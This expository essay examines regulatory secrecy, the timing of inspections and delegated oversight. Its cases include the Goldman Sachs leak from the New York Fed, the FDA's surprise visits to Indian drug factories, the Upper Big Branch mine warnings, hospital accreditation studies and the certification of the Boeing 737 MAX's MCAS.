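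TRAC lists only two prosecutions under the Trade Secrets Act for the 2026 fiscal year. This may be because officials rarely leak, but leaks are also hard to trace, and prosecutors sometimes choose a different charge, such as theft.

Britain's rule for financial regulators covers more people. Section 348 of the Financial Services and Markets Act 2000 binds the regulators and anyone who gets confidential information from them, directly or indirectly. They generally can't disclose it without consent from both whoever supplied it and whoever it concerns. Regulators can share it with the police and other authorities for certain purposes, and can publish summaries that don't identify anyone. Breaking the rule can lead to up to two years in prison.

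### Requests from the public

Anyone can ask an American federal agency for its records under the Freedom of Information Act. Without an exception, a company could use the Act to get its competitor's inspection file. Exemption 4 therefore lets agencies withhold trade secrets and confidential commercial information that they obtained from others. Courts have generally read the Trade Secrets Act, which restricts what federal employees may disclose, as covering everything this exemption covers, so agencies usually have to withhold it.

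For decades, most courts treated information that a company was forced to give the government as confidential only if releasing it was likely to cause the company substantial competitive harm or make such information harder to get in future. The Supreme Court rejected the competitive harm test in *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019). A South Dakota newspaper had asked the Department of Agriculture how much each shop took in food stamps every year, and a grocers' trade association fought the release. The Court ruled six to three for the grocers, holding that commercial information is confidential at least where its owner customarily keeps it private and the government has given an assurance of privacy. It left open whether the assurance is always necessary.

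Justice Breyer, in partial dissent, would have required the government to show that release would cause some genuine harm. He worried that companies and agencies tend to treat anything they don't have to publish as secret. A 2016 amendment may meet some of this concern, because agencies must now foresee harm to an interest that the exemption protects before they withhold a record. The amendment didn't apply to the newspaper's request, which was older.

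Banks have even stronger protection, because Exemption 8 covers reports of bank examinations and anything related to them, and an agency doesn't have to show that the bank treats the information as private. In Britain, the Freedom of Information Act exempts information that another law forbids an authority to disclose, so section 348 overrides a request from the public.

### Confidential supervisory information

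A bank may not publish its own examination report. The report is confidential supervisory information, and the agency that wrote it treats it as government property. According to the Federal Reserve Board's *Order Regarding Cross Motions for Summary Disposition* (2021), a ruling by an administrative judge, the Federal Reserve's version of this rule in 2014 covered examiners' working papers, even ones the bank had never seen, and anything derived from an examination report. It also covered the bank's CAMELS rating, a composite score for its capital, assets, management, earnings, ability to meet withdrawals and sensitivity to market risk. A bank could show this material to its outside lawyers and accountants, but only on its own premises, and they couldn't keep copies.

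A bank with an excellent rating therefore can't advertise it, and a bank facing false rumours can't answer them by publishing what its examiners wrote. A bank can still publish facts about itself, such as its losses. The OCC (2026) gives the example of a bank's business plan. The copy in the OCC's examination file is confidential supervisory information, but the copy on the bank's computer usually isn't.

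That explanation comes from an August 2026 proposal to loosen the OCC's rules. National banks mostly need permission to share supervisory information, so a company that wants to buy a bank has trouble finding out what examiners think is wrong with it. The OCC would let banks share the information without asking in six situations, including with affiliated companies, serious merger partners and candidates for top jobs. Most recipients would have to sign a confidentiality agreement. Comments on the proposal closed on 5 October. The FDIC proposed similar changes in June. In a memo titled *FDIC and OCC Propose New Frameworks for Disclosure of Confidential Supervisory Information* (2026), the law firm Simpson Thacher doubts that either proposal settles the harder question of who controls a bank's internal documents when they discuss its regulatory problems.

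### Lawyers' advice

Companies are especially reluctant to hand over advice from their lawyers. Legal privilege normally lets a company keep such advice from opponents in a lawsuit, but a company that shows it to an outsider generally loses the privilege. This can happen even if the outsider works for the government. The Massachusetts Institute of Technology gave legal bills and minutes to a defence agency that audited its contracts, and in 1997 a federal appeals court held that the university could no longer withhold them from the tax authorities.

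Congress removed this risk for banks in 2006. Under section 1828(x) of title 12, a bank that gives privileged documents to its supervisor keeps its privilege against everyone else. A customer suing the bank can't get the documents by arguing that examiners have already read them.

The OCC has its own privilege, which protects its opinions about a bank. The bank can't waive it, so even if both sides in a lawsuit want to use an examination report, the OCC can object. A court can override the objection if the need is great enough.

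Private auditors have no equivalent of section 1828(x). Most American courts hold that a company waives attorney-client privilege over a lawyer's advice when it shows that advice to its auditor. Material prepared for a lawsuit is better protected. In 2010 the federal appeals court in Washington held that Dow Chemical hadn't lost the protection for such material by giving it to Deloitte, its auditor, because Deloitte wasn't Dow's opponent and was expected to keep it confidential.

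A company that expects to lose a large lawsuit has good reason to keep its lawyers' frank estimate of the loss from its auditor, even though the auditor needs it to judge whether the company has set aside enough money to cover it. In 1975, American lawyers and accountants agreed on the limited answers lawyers would give to auditors' questions. These answers give the auditor some evidence, but less than a bank examiner could ask for.

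### The documents that reached Goldman Sachs

Rohit Bansal worked at the New York Fed for seven years before joining the investment bank Goldman Sachs in July 2014. The New York Fed's ethics office had notified him in writing that until February 2015 he couldn't work for one Goldman client, a bank he used to supervise. According to *Goldman Sachs fined $50 million in ‘revolving-door’ case*, he gave Goldman the notice, and Goldman assigned him to that client anyway.

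Bansal's friend Jason Gross still worked at the New York Fed. BloombergQuint's *Former Goldman Sachs Banker Barred From Industry Over Fed Leak* reports that Bansal got about 35 documents from Gross on about 20 occasions. Bansal passed information from them to colleagues, apparently to impress his bosses. A Goldman partner reported the scheme to the authorities, according to the Daily Herald, and the New York Fed fired Gross that October.

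In November 2015, Bansal and Gross pleaded guilty to misdemeanour theft, and the Federal Reserve Board (2015) announced that both were barred from banking. Prosecutors wanted Bansal to go to prison, but the judge said the crime had done no harm and gave him two years' probation and a $5,000 fine. Gross got a year's probation.

Goldman paid much more, settling with New York State's financial regulator for $50 million and a three-year ban on some advisory work, according to American Banker's *Goldman Agrees to Pay $50M to Settle N.Y. Fed Leak Case*. The Federal Reserve Board (2016) then fined Goldman $36.3 million after finding that its staff had used confidential supervisory information in presentations to win business, and that the firm had lacked adequate controls since at least 2012.

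The Federal Reserve also pursued Joseph Jiampietro, the managing director Bansal worked for. Jiampietro argued that the secrecy rule applied only to information that had left the agency through official channels, which would mean that someone who found an examination report on a train could use or share it freely. The judge disagreed, and found in 2021 that Jiampietro had committed misconduct, but that the two sides still disputed how far he was to blame. He accepted a permanent ban before a hearing could settle that dispute, and the Federal Reserve Board (2022) closed the case more than seven years after the leak.

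The authorities learned of this leak because somebody at the receiving company came forward. Large fines on companies make that more likely, since a partner who says nothing puts the whole firm at risk. The threat of prison seems weaker, and a theft charge might be harder to prove today. In 2022 the federal appeals court in New York held that a health agency's confidential plans were not its property under the theft law. The OCC plans to drop a warning about criminal penalties from its rules, citing recent case law as one reason, though it could still refer an extraordinary case to prosecutors.

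These penalties do little to deter foreign hackers. In 2025 the OCC disclosed that intruders had been reading its staff's emails, including some with sensitive information about banks' finances, and several large banks cut back on what they sent it electronically. In July 2026 the bank regulators said they would send and store less of the most sensitive material and would sometimes read it at the bank instead (Sanneh 2026, *Regulators tighten handling of sensitive exam data*). In an announcement published by the FDIC, the agencies also promised to tell banks about serious breaches within 72 hours. *Regulators answered half of banks' data-security asks* (Pape 2026) points out that nobody can enforce this promise, while a binding rule gives banks only 36 hours to report their own breaches.

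### Should the public see what supervisors find?

One argument for secrecy is that managers will be more open about a weakness if they don't expect to read about it in a newspaper, and examiners may write more bluntly if their reports stay private. The OCC also worries that publishing a warning about a bank could cause a run. A bank lends out or invests most of its deposits, so it can fail if enough customers want their money at once, even if its loans are sound.

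But secrecy also protects the supervisor, because voters can't tell whether examiners did their job. Investors also can't tell a bank that has fixed its problems from one that has ignored them. At Silicon Valley Bank, the public learned of the 31 open findings only after the bank had collapsed and the Federal Reserve published its review. If customers had known in 2021 that examiners doubted the bank's plans for coping with withdrawals, some might have left gradually, and managers would have had a stronger reason to fix the plans. But the news might also have set off the run two years earlier.

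The OCC concedes that its current rules make it harder to hold the agency accountable. It proposes that files at least 25 years old should normally be open to freedom of information requests, because by then most of the people involved will have left and the criticisms will be out of date. Files that old would be useful to historians but not to depositors.

In 1989, Congress required regulators to publish formal enforcement orders against banks, but examiners' findings and ratings stayed secret. Under current law, an agency can delay publishing an order for a reasonable time if publication would seriously threaten a bank's safety.

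Anya Kleymenova and Rimmy Tomy studied the effects of the 1989 law in *Observing Enforcement* (2022). After it passed, regulators issued more orders and acted sooner, but also relied more on publicly visible signs of trouble. Banks that received orders lost uninsured deposits, especially if newspapers covered the order, and failed faster even though their capital improved. Publication therefore seems to have made regulators more active, but the fear about depositors had some basis. The law passed during a banking crisis, which makes its effects hard to isolate, although the results held when the authors tried to account for the crisis.

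British regulators have been more cautious. In 2024 the Financial Conduct Authority proposed naming more of the companies it was investigating, but it dropped the plan in March 2025 after strong opposition from the industry and politicians.

### Publishing what the FDA finds

Publication is less dangerous for drug makers, because bad news about a factory doesn't make its drugs any worse. The FDA posts some of its inspectors' Form 483 reports, with trade secrets blacked out, and people can request others. Readers have to treat the reports with some care, since a Form 483 isn't the agency's final judgement.

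The FDA has recently gone further by publishing complete response letters for drugs it hasn't approved. These letters tell a company why the agency won't approve its application as it stands, and the reasons may include problems that inspectors found at a factory. The FDA used to publish them only after it had approved the drug, if at all, so investors and patients relied on the company's account of a rejection. In 2015 Peter Lurie and colleagues at the FDA compared 61 letters with the companies' press releases, which mentioned only about 14% of the points in the letters. Seven letters reported a higher death rate among patients taking the drug, but only one press release mentioned this.

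In July 2025 the FDA published more than 200 letters about applications from 2020 to 2024. In September it added 89 letters about pending or withdrawn applications and promised to release new letters promptly. One lawyer warned that this might break the agency's own disclosure rules, according to RAPS's *FDA to publish CRLs promptly as drugs are rejected*.

An unnamed company filed a formal petition objecting that companies had too little say in the process and that the FDA hadn't blacked out all their confidential information. The agency stopped publishing drug rejection letters in April 2026 while it worked on a formal policy, according to Applied Clinical Trials' *FDA Pauses Real-Time Release of Drug Rejection Letters* (2026). On 10 July, days after confirming the pause, it posted 14 more, according to Fierce Biotech's *FDA releases 14 new drug rejection letters*.

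Companies now have to assume that investors will compare their statements with the FDA's letter. Debevoise's *FDA’s Real-Time Release of Complete Response Letters (“CRLs”)* (2026), a law firm's briefing, warns that any discrepancy could lead to a lawsuit. Analysts quoted in BioSpace's *FDA’s CRL transparency policy is boosting biopharma accountability* say companies already describe their rejections more fully. Investors still can't check everything, because the FDA blacks out parts of the letters and keeps the minutes of its meetings with companies private.

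## Does it matter whether the company knows inspectors are coming?

A company that knows when inspectors will arrive has time to prepare, and some of that preparation is useful to everyone. Clerks can fetch old records from storage, and the engineer who understands the process can be there to explain it. A factory that makes a drug only a few weeks a year can schedule a batch so that inspectors see the work. The company may also replace a broken air filter, and if the new one stays in place, patients benefit whatever the company's motive.

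But the company can also use the time to coach its staff, forge missing records or suspend a dangerous practice until the inspectors leave. It may even prevent the visit. In June 2016 the FDA called off an announced inspection of Vikshara, an Indian drug company, after the company said striking workers were blocking the entrance. The FDA later accused the company of inventing the strike (Mezher 2017, *FDA Warns Indian Firm for Impeding Inspection*).

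### A worked example

Suppose that a factory saves $10,000 a day by leaving its ventilation off, and that it works 250 days a year. An inspector who finds the ventilation off will fine the company $3 million. On any given day, there is a 1 in 250 chance that the inspector comes. The expected fine for cheating on that day is

$3,000,000 × 1/250 = $12,000.

This is more than the $10,000 the company would save, so a company that cares only about money will run the ventilation every day.

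Now suppose the inspector comes once a year on a date the company knows. The company runs the ventilation that day and leaves it off for the other 249, saving $2.49 million without risking a fine. Even a $300 million fine would make no difference, because the inspector never sees a violation.

A short warning can also make cheating profitable. If visits are random, but a warning from the guard at the gate gives the company a one in four chance of turning the ventilation on in time, the expected fine falls to $9,000. The inspector also has to be able to come back soon. If the company knows there will be exactly one visit a year, it can cheat safely for the rest of the year after that visit, even if the date was a surprise.

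Predictable visits can work better than random ones when inspectors are very scarce. If the daily chance of a visit is only 1 in 500, the expected fine is $6,000, and the company will cheat every day and accept an occasional fine. If it knew the date, it would at least turn on the ventilation that day. The economist Edward Lazear made a general version of this argument in 2006. One of his examples was speeding, where police who are too few to deter drivers everywhere may do better to announce which roads they are watching. Announcing the roads makes sense if some are much more dangerous than others, but a factory's workers would gain little from one day of clean air every two years.

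### Surprise visits to Indian drug factories

The FDA usually inspects American drug factories without warning, but has usually told foreign factories in advance. Foreign factories could get up to 12 weeks' notice, according to congressional testimony reported by RAPS. Hogan Lovells' *FDA announces expanded use of unannounced inspections at foreign manufacturing facilities* points out that no American law or FDA regulation required this notice. The FDA gave it mostly for practical reasons. Inspectors needed visas, and according to FDAnews' *FDA Begins Unannounced Inspections in India* (2022), transport could be unreliable in remote areas and some economic zones required an escort.

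In January 2014 the FDA began giving Indian factories one business day's notice or less. The journalist Katherine Eban (2019) describes the first surprise visit, to a factory in northern India owned by Ranbaxy, a company that had pleaded guilty the year before to felonies related to falsifying drug data. The FDA had planned to arrive on a Monday. Fearing a leak, the official in charge booked flights outside the agency's travel system and moved the visit to Sunday. The inspectors found dozens of workers backdating training, laboratory and cleaning records in preparation for the next day, a notebook listing the documents they still had to forge, and a sample preparation room full of flies. The FDA then blocked the factory's drugs from the United States.

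The workers were evidently expecting inspectors on Monday. Had the inspectors arrived a day later, they would have seen only the results of the forgery. At another factory, inspectors found perfect paperwork for sterility tests on samples that didn't exist.

The programme also stopped companies from booking inspectors' travel. Some companies had taken inspectors shopping, golfing or to the Taj Mahal. Hotel staff had passed on inspectors' itineraries, which managers at different companies shared in a WhatsApp group.

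Eban reports that under the programme, the rate of inspections ending in "official action indicated", the FDA's most serious outcome, rose by almost 60%. This outcome means the problems are bad enough for the agency to act on. The increase is weaker evidence than the Sunday visit, because the FDA may also have been choosing worse factories or looking harder for forged data after the Ranbaxy case. The law firm AGG says the agency has often saved surprise foreign visits for companies it already suspected.

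Such rates can be misleading, as the pandemic showed. From July 2020 the FDA announced all its inspections, at home and abroad. Yet 30% of its drug inspections in the 2021 fiscal year had the most serious outcome, up from 13% in 2019, according to the GAO. This was probably because the agency made far fewer visits and devoted more of them to factories with a known problem. A similar change in which factories it visited could account for some of the increase in India.

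The FDA ended the programme in the summer of 2015. It told the GAO that the programme had lacked a proper protocol and criteria for judging it, and that the agency needed to analyse the data collected so far. Eban suggests that political pressure to approve more cheap medicines was another motive. The FDA did stop involving companies in inspectors' travel arrangements.

The share of FDA inspections in India with the most serious outcome fell from 26% in 2014 to 13% in 2023, according to an industry report summarised by Industry Experts. Fear of surprise visits may have led some factories to improve, but the fall may also reflect a change in which factories the FDA visited.

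### The FDA tries again

In March 2022 the FDA began a second, better-designed trial in India, which it later extended to China. The agency plans about 250 inspections with at least eight weeks' notice and about 250 with 72 hours' notice or less, sometimes under an hour. GAO's *Drug Safety* (2022) had recommended that the FDA set measurable objectives and decide beforehand how to analyse the results, and the FDA did both.

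By May 2024 the FDA had started 94 surprise inspections in India and 16 in China, where travel restrictions and new national security laws had slowed it down. Two early surprise visits in India failed because one factory had gone out of business and the other wasn't ready for inspection. The FDA sent those inspectors to other factories the next day.

A bigger drawback of surprise visits is that they take more staff. For safety, the FDA sends two inspectors on each one, while it used to send one on most foreign inspections. In June 2024, four of its seven inspector posts in India and seven of its nine in China were vacant. If surprise visits take twice the staff, the FDA can make only half as many, so each has to be about twice as likely to find a serious problem to be worthwhile.

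The FDA didn't wait for the results of the full evaluation, which it expected to take several years. In May 2025 it said it would make more unannounced visits to foreign factories, including those that make food. Its commissioner, Martin Makary, called the old practice a "double standard". The agency said it found serious problems more than twice as often abroad as at home, even though foreign factories had time to prepare. That difference is a good reason to inspect foreign factories more, but we can't tell from it how much they were hiding.

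The FDA also said it still announces some American inspections to make sure the right records and staff are available. It made more unannounced drug inspections in India and China in the 2026 fiscal year than the year before, according to RAPS's *FDA unannounced foreign inspections in China and India increased in FY 2026*. The trial is supposed to find out whether surprise works better, and an increase in visits alone doesn't show that it does.

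### The guards at Upper Big Branch

Even if inspectors arrive unannounced, the company may have time to react before the inspectors reach the place they want to see. On 5 April 2010, an explosion at the Upper Big Branch coal mine in West Virginia killed 29 miners. Federal investigators concluded that burning methane had ignited coal dust, which the mine's owner, Massey Energy, had allowed to build up.

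American law requires inspectors to examine every underground mine in full at least four times a year, and makes it a crime to warn anyone that they are coming. But guards at Upper Big Branch announced inspectors' arrival over the radio, and dispatchers phoned the warning to crews underground. Because the inspectors had to travel a long way through the mine, crews had time to improve the airflow or cover coal dust with crushed limestone, which makes the dust less likely to explode.

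The warnings would have made conditions at the mine look better than they normally were, but inspectors still issued more than 500 citations and orders there in 2009.

Giving advance notice carried a maximum of six months in prison and a $1,000 fine. Prosecutors got longer sentences with other charges. The mine's security chief, Hughie Stover, got three years for lying to investigators about the warnings and trying to destroy records. Gary May, a superintendent, got 21 months after pleading guilty to a conspiracy to obstruct inspectors that included the warnings. In 2015 a jury convicted Massey's former chief executive, Don Blankenship, of conspiring to violate safety standards, and he served a year.

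After the disaster, inspectors began making extra surprise visits to mines with poor records and sometimes took control of the phones as soon as they arrived. The rule against announcing an inspector's presence at a nuclear plant deals with the same problem.

### Air monitors that run every sixth day

The clearest evidence about predictable inspection comes from air pollution monitoring. Many official monitors in the United States measured fine particles only every sixth day, on a schedule the government published in advance. In *Unwatched Pollution* (2021), the economist Eric Zou used satellite data to find that pollution near these monitors was about 1.6% lower on days when they were on than on days when they were off.

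Weather doesn't follow a six-day cycle, so it is unlikely to explain the gap. The gap also disappeared where monitors had closed. Cities issued more air quality warnings on monitored days, which suggests that local governments were helping to reduce pollution on those days. The average gap across all the monitored areas was small, at 1.6%, but it was larger when a city was at risk of breaking the federal limits.

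### Inspections in hospitals

American hospitals seem to react similarly once inspectors arrive. The Joint Commission, a private body that accredits hospitals, visits each one without warning every 18 to 36 months, usually for a week. *Patient Mortality During Unannounced Accreditation Surveys at US Hospitals* (Barnett, Olenski and Jena, 2017) compared older and disabled patients admitted to 1,984 hospitals during inspection weeks with those admitted in the three weeks before and after. The timing was close to random for patients, and the two groups were similar.

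Of the patients admitted during an inspection, 7.03% died within 30 days, compared with 7.21% of those admitted in the other weeks. After adjustment for small differences between the patients, the gap was 0.12 percentage points, or about one death in every 830 admissions. The confidence interval runs from 0.01 to 0.22 points, so the true effect could be close to zero. In large teaching hospitals, the gap was 0.38 points.

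The study found no significant change in infections or the other specific safety problems it measured. Miller's *Under Scrutiny* reports that the researchers thought doctors and nurses might have been more careful. Barnett compared the staff to drivers who slow down when they see a police car. If that is right, even a surprise inspection gives too favourable a picture after the first few hours, because staff know that the inspectors are there. Hospitals also know roughly when to expect the next visit, and many train their staff for it, as AcademyHealth notes.

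This study compared inspection weeks with ordinary weeks, and didn't test whether surprise matters. Few studies have tested this, and a 2013 review, *Unannounced, compared with announced inspections*, found only three relevant articles.

The best direct test is a Danish trial, *Unannounced versus Announced Hospital Surveys* (Ehlers, Simonsen and colleagues, 2017). It randomly assigned 12 public hospitals to surprise visits and 11 to announced ones. The researchers gave all 23 a date for a meeting with managers and let them assume that inspectors would come in the two days before it. Inspectors came to the surprise-visit hospitals about three months early. The inspectors checked 113 indicators, including whether staff identified patients properly and gave medicines safely.

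Inspectors found a problem in 4.0% of their checks on surprise visits and 3.5% on announced ones, a difference that was not statistically significant. The trial was designed to detect a rise from 5% to 10%, and its results make a difference that large unlikely. But the confidence interval still allows for surprise visits finding problems in about 2.5 percentage points more of the checks, a big increase from 3.5%. Results from the same hospital also resembled each other much more than the researchers had expected, which made the trial less precise than planned.

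The hospitals also had little reason to prepare, because the results would stay private and couldn't affect their accreditation. Many Danish doctors already thought accreditation wasted their time, and managers may have decided not to prepare. We therefore can't learn much from the trial about a factory that could lose its biggest market.

### Why the results differ

Surprise mattered more at Ranbaxy than in the Danish hospitals partly because the company had more to lose, and partly because its problems were quicker to hide. Miners can improve the flow of air in minutes, and office workers can forge a stack of forms over a weekend. A hospital will find it much harder to change how hundreds of nurses check patients' names, and a factory can't replace a badly designed production line in eight weeks. A rule that gives companies 24 hours' notice could therefore work well for some problems and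 be useless for others at the same site.

It also matters whether inspectors watch what people do or examine evidence that lasts. The air monitors recorded only the days when they were on, so polluters could cut emissions just for those days. A continuous, tamper-proof record would have covered every day. The IAEA's seals and cameras provide such a record for nuclear material, and the uranium dust at Kalaye Electric remained as evidence without anyone keeping records. Paper records last too, but they help only if the company can't rewrite them before the visit.

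Inspections can also have lasting benefits when they uncover problems that take a long time to fix. A guard fitted to a dangerous machine usually outlasts the extra care a nurse takes during an inspection. David Levine, Michael Toffel and Matthew Johnson (2012) studied surprise safety inspections that California had assigned at random to workplaces in high-risk industries. They compared 409 inspected workplaces with 409 similar, eligible workplaces that weren't chosen. Injury claims fell by 9.4% more at the inspected workplaces, and the cost of injuries by 26% more, with no detectable loss of jobs. The study didn't include announced inspections, so it can't show how much of the improvement came from surprise.

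Inspectors can walk through the factory unannounced, as EU notified bodies sometimes do, and then make an appointment to see the engineers and the archives. The appointment will be more useful if they copy or seal the important records on the first day.

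## Can a regulator let the manufacturer's own staff do the inspecting?

The engineers who know best whether a new airliner meets its many safety requirements usually work for the manufacturer. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) authorises some of these engineers to make official findings on its behalf, an arrangement called delegation. The FAA gets inspectors who understand the design and are on site all year, but they still work for a company that wants to sell the aircraft.

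### How a design gets approved

An American airliner needs three kinds of approval. A type certificate covers the design, a production certificate covers the factory's ability to copy it, and an airworthiness certificate covers each individual aircraft. According to the FAA's *How it Works* (2026), the approval of a design goes roughly like this:

1. **Application.** The manufacturer briefs the FAA on the aircraft and applies. The FAA assigns a project manager and makes a first assessment of the risks.
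2. **Certification basis.** The FAA decides which rules apply. It can write special conditions for unusual features, grant exemptions, or accept a different feature that is equally safe.
3. **Means of compliance.** The two sides agree on how the manufacturer will show that it meets each rule, for example by calculation, simulation or flight test. They work out difficult points in documents called issue papers.
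4. **Certification plans.** The manufacturer sets out the tests and analyses in detail, and the FAA reviews the plans.
5. **Tests.** The manufacturer tests the aircraft on the ground and in the air. The FAA checks that the prototype matches the drawings and oversees flight tests of its own.
6. **Findings of compliance.** For each requirement, the FAA or someone acting for it decides whether the evidence is good enough.
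7. **Type certificate.** The FAA approves the design.

The FAA's right of access is about as broad as it could be. Under the eCFR's *Inspection and tests* (14 CFR 21.33), an applicant for a certificate must allow "any inspection and any flight and ground test necessary to determine compliance". The applicant has to do its own tests first, and generally can't change the aircraft between passing them and presenting it to the FAA. A similar rule, the Code of Federal Regulations' *Inspections and tests*, opens factories and their suppliers to inspection. A manufacturer that refuses won't get its certificate, so the FAA doesn't need a warrant or a fine to enforce these rules.

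### Why the FAA delegates

Section 44702(d) of title 49 of the U.S. Code (*Issuance of certificates*) lets the FAA delegate examining, testing and inspecting, and even issuing the certificate, to a qualified private person. The FAA can withdraw this power at any time for any reason, and can reconsider anything the person has decided.

The FAA says it doesn't have the resources to do all the work itself, and that delegating routine tasks lets it concentrate on critical safety issues and new technology. Some delegation is uncontroversial, such as letting private doctors examine pilots. In 2019 the FAA's acting head, Daniel Elwell, told the Senate that taking all the work back would require about 10,000 more employees and $1.8 billion. Elwell was defending the system, so his estimate may be high, but taking the work back would clearly be expensive.

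The FAA used to appoint individual engineers at manufacturers to act on its behalf. In 2005 it created Organization Designation Authorization (ODA), a programme under which it authorises a whole unit within a company to do so. Until 2022, the company could choose the unit's members under procedures that the FAA had approved. Boeing's unit had about 1,500 people in 2019. The FAA office that supervised it had 45, including 24 engineers, and also had to make the findings that the FAA had not delegated to Boeing.

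The FAA certified the Boeing 737 MAX in March 2017. In a guide to certification later that year, the FAA and industry looked forward to "progressively less direct involvement of the FAA" in manufacturers' compliance work.

### How MCAS grew

The 737 dates from the 1960s, and the MAX was its twelfth derivative. When a manufacturer changes an approved design, it generally has to show only that the changed parts, and the parts they affect, meet current rules. Boeing's certification basis for the MAX therefore mixed rules from 1967 with much newer ones.

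The MAX's engines were larger than those on earlier 737s and mounted further forward, and in some manoeuvres they tended to push the nose up. Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). It pushed the nose down by moving the stabiliser, the small horizontal wing at the tail, without a command from the pilots.

The first version of MCAS was for sharp turns at high speed, which airline pilots rarely make. It acted only if the aircraft was both turning hard and meeting the air at a steep angle, and it could move the stabiliser by about 0.6 degrees. Flight tests then showed that the MAX also behaved unacceptably when close to stalling at low speed, so Boeing extended MCAS in 2016 to cover this. The new version didn't require a hard turn, so a single faulty sensor could trigger it. It could also move the stabiliser by up to 2.5 degrees, and if the pilots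 corrected the movement, it could start again five seconds later.

The safety case depended on how quickly pilots would react. FAA guidance told test pilots to allow one second to notice a fault and three more to respond, and Boeing assumed that airline pilots would also respond within four seconds. MCAS moved the stabiliser at 0.27 degrees a second, so in that time it would move

0.27 × 4 ≈ 1.1 degrees,

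which pilots should be able to handle. The full 2.5 degrees takes a little over nine seconds. The Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), by experts from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign aviation authorities, found no studies that supported the FAA's reaction times. Test pilots know which fault is coming, while an airline crew has to work it out, perhaps with several alarms going off.

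The reviewers also questioned some of Boeing's other figures. For an MCAS failure that Boeing classed as "hazardous", the limit was a probability of 1 in 10 million. Boeing's analysis took credit for a 1 in 1,000 chance that the aircraft would be in the relevant part of its flying range. With that factor, the system itself could fail 1,000 times as often and still pass:

1/10,000 × 1/1,000 = 1/10,000,000.

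The reviewers said that this wasn't a standard approach, and that the 1 in 1,000 figure was meant for choosing flight tests.

### What the FAA's engineers knew

The FAA knew MCAS existed. But Boeing had written many of the MAX's certification documents as revisions of documents for the previous 737, so the description of MCAS was scattered across several of them. The certification plans never mentioned that MCAS now worked at low speed. FAA engineers got only a summary of Boeing's hazard analysis, and they got it when the aircraft was almost ready for the FAA's flight tests, too late to influence the design. The assumptions behind the analysis were in internal Boeing papers. Different groups at the FAA heard different things about MCAS, and it was hard for any of them to see what the whole system could do.

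The FAA initially kept the safety documents on MCAS for its own review, but later delegated them to Boeing's unit. It also delegated acceptance of about 40% of the certification plans at the start, and more as the project went on. The Joint Authorities Technical Review thought that engineers who fully understood MCAS would probably have demanded an issue paper, because Boeing was using the stabiliser in a new way. That paper would probably have revealed that the stabiliser could overpower the elevator, the part of the tail that pilots control directly. The reviewers had the benefit of hindsight, but some other regulators already required manufacturers to tell them about novel features.

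Pilots knew even less. In March 2016 Mark Forkner, Boeing's chief technical pilot for the MAX, asked the FAA to let Boeing leave MCAS out of the crew manual, saying that pilots wouldn't notice it and that it worked only far outside normal flight. The FAA agreed. Its group that decided how much training pilots needed didn't know that MCAS could also act at low speed. That November, after seeing it do so in a simulator, Forkner told a colleague that he had unknowingly lied to the regulators, but he didn't correct the record. Boeing had a financial reason to avoid extra training, because it had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft if its pilots needed simulator sessions.

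In a 2021 settlement with the Justice Department, Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA. A jury acquitted one of them, Mark Forkner, the following year, after his lawyers argued that Boeing's engineers had withheld information from him too.

The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) is harsher on Boeing than the joint review. The committee's Democratic staff wrote it, and Republican members called it partisan, according to Airline Weekly's *737 MAX Accidents 'Horrific Culmination' of Boeing, FAA Missteps, House Says*. But some of its evidence comes from Boeing's own records. According to notes from a 2013 meeting, Boeing staff warned that calling MCAS a new function might mean more certification work and training. They decided to describe it to outsiders as an addition to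 an older system, and a Boeing employee who represented the FAA agreed. In 2012, a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond to a simulated MCAS fault and called the result catastrophic. The investigators found no evidence that Boeing told the FAA. With the final version of MCAS, a pilot that slow would have faced the full 2.5 degrees of stabilizer movement.

### The two crashes

On 29 October 2018, a faulty sensor on a Lion Air MAX set off MCAS more than 20 times before the aircraft crashed into the sea near Jakarta, killing all 189 people on board. The FAA told airlines how pilots should respond to such a fault. In December it estimated that, without a fix, the MAX could have about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet. It let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing rewrote the software.

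On 10 March 2019, an Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed soon after take-off from Addis Ababa, killing 157 people. MCAS had again acted on false data from one sensor. The FAA grounded the MAX three days later, after most other countries had done so.

The safety issues listed in the FAA's review of the MAX (FAA, 2022) included MCAS's reliance on a single sensor, its repeated commands, and how far it could move the stabiliser. Boeing's new software compares two sensors, acts only once per event, and leaves pilots enough control to pull the nose up. The FAA let the MAX return to service in November 2020.

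### The 2020 reforms

In December 2020 Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. Several of its rules answer specific failures on the MAX:

| What happened on the MAX | What the law now requires for airliners |
|---|---|
| Certification plans didn't describe the stronger MCAS | The manufacturer must tell the FAA about any system that moves the controls without a pilot's command, how it can fail, and any later change that matters |
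| The crew manual left MCAS out | Manuals must describe such systems and explain what to do if they fail |
| The FAA delegated safety documents on MCAS | The FAA can't delegate findings on critical features until it has checked the assumptions about how people will react, unless the task is routine |
| Boeing chose the members of its own unit | The FAA must approve each new member, normally within 30 days |
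| Delegated staff felt pressure from the company | Supervisors may not interfere with their work for the FAA |

The disclosure rule applies even when the FAA has delegated the work to the manufacturer's own engineers, so the manufacturer can't defend itself by saying that those engineers knew. Each knowing violation can cost up to $1 million, and a company pilot who knowingly makes a false statement about these matters loses their airline pilot's certificate.

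The law defines interference broadly. In FindLaw's copy, it includes threats, harassment, and giving delegated staff other duties that conflict with their work for the FAA. The reporting channel is weaker, because staff have to report interference to an office at their own company, which investigates before passing the report to the FAA.

The FAA was slow to put some of this into practice. It published an interim policy on disclosure, *Submittal and Disclosure of Safety Critical Information by Applicants* (2023), almost three years after the law passed.

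### The door plug

On 5 January 2024, a panel blew out of the side of an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX 9 shortly after takeoff from Portland, Oregon. The panel, called a door plug, filled a space where some airlines have an emergency exit. The aircraft landed safely, with only minor injuries. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) found that the four bolts that should have held the plug in place were missing. Workers at Boeing's factory had opened the plug to repair rivets and kept no record of it, so nobody knew to check the bolts afterwards.

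Since 2019, the FAA had been issuing the airworthiness certificates for new MAX aircraft itself, so its own inspectors, not Boeing's, had cleared this one the previous autumn. Taking back the final check didn't help catch the defect with the bolts, because workers had already covered them with a cabin wall, and nobody inspecting a finished aircraft would see them.

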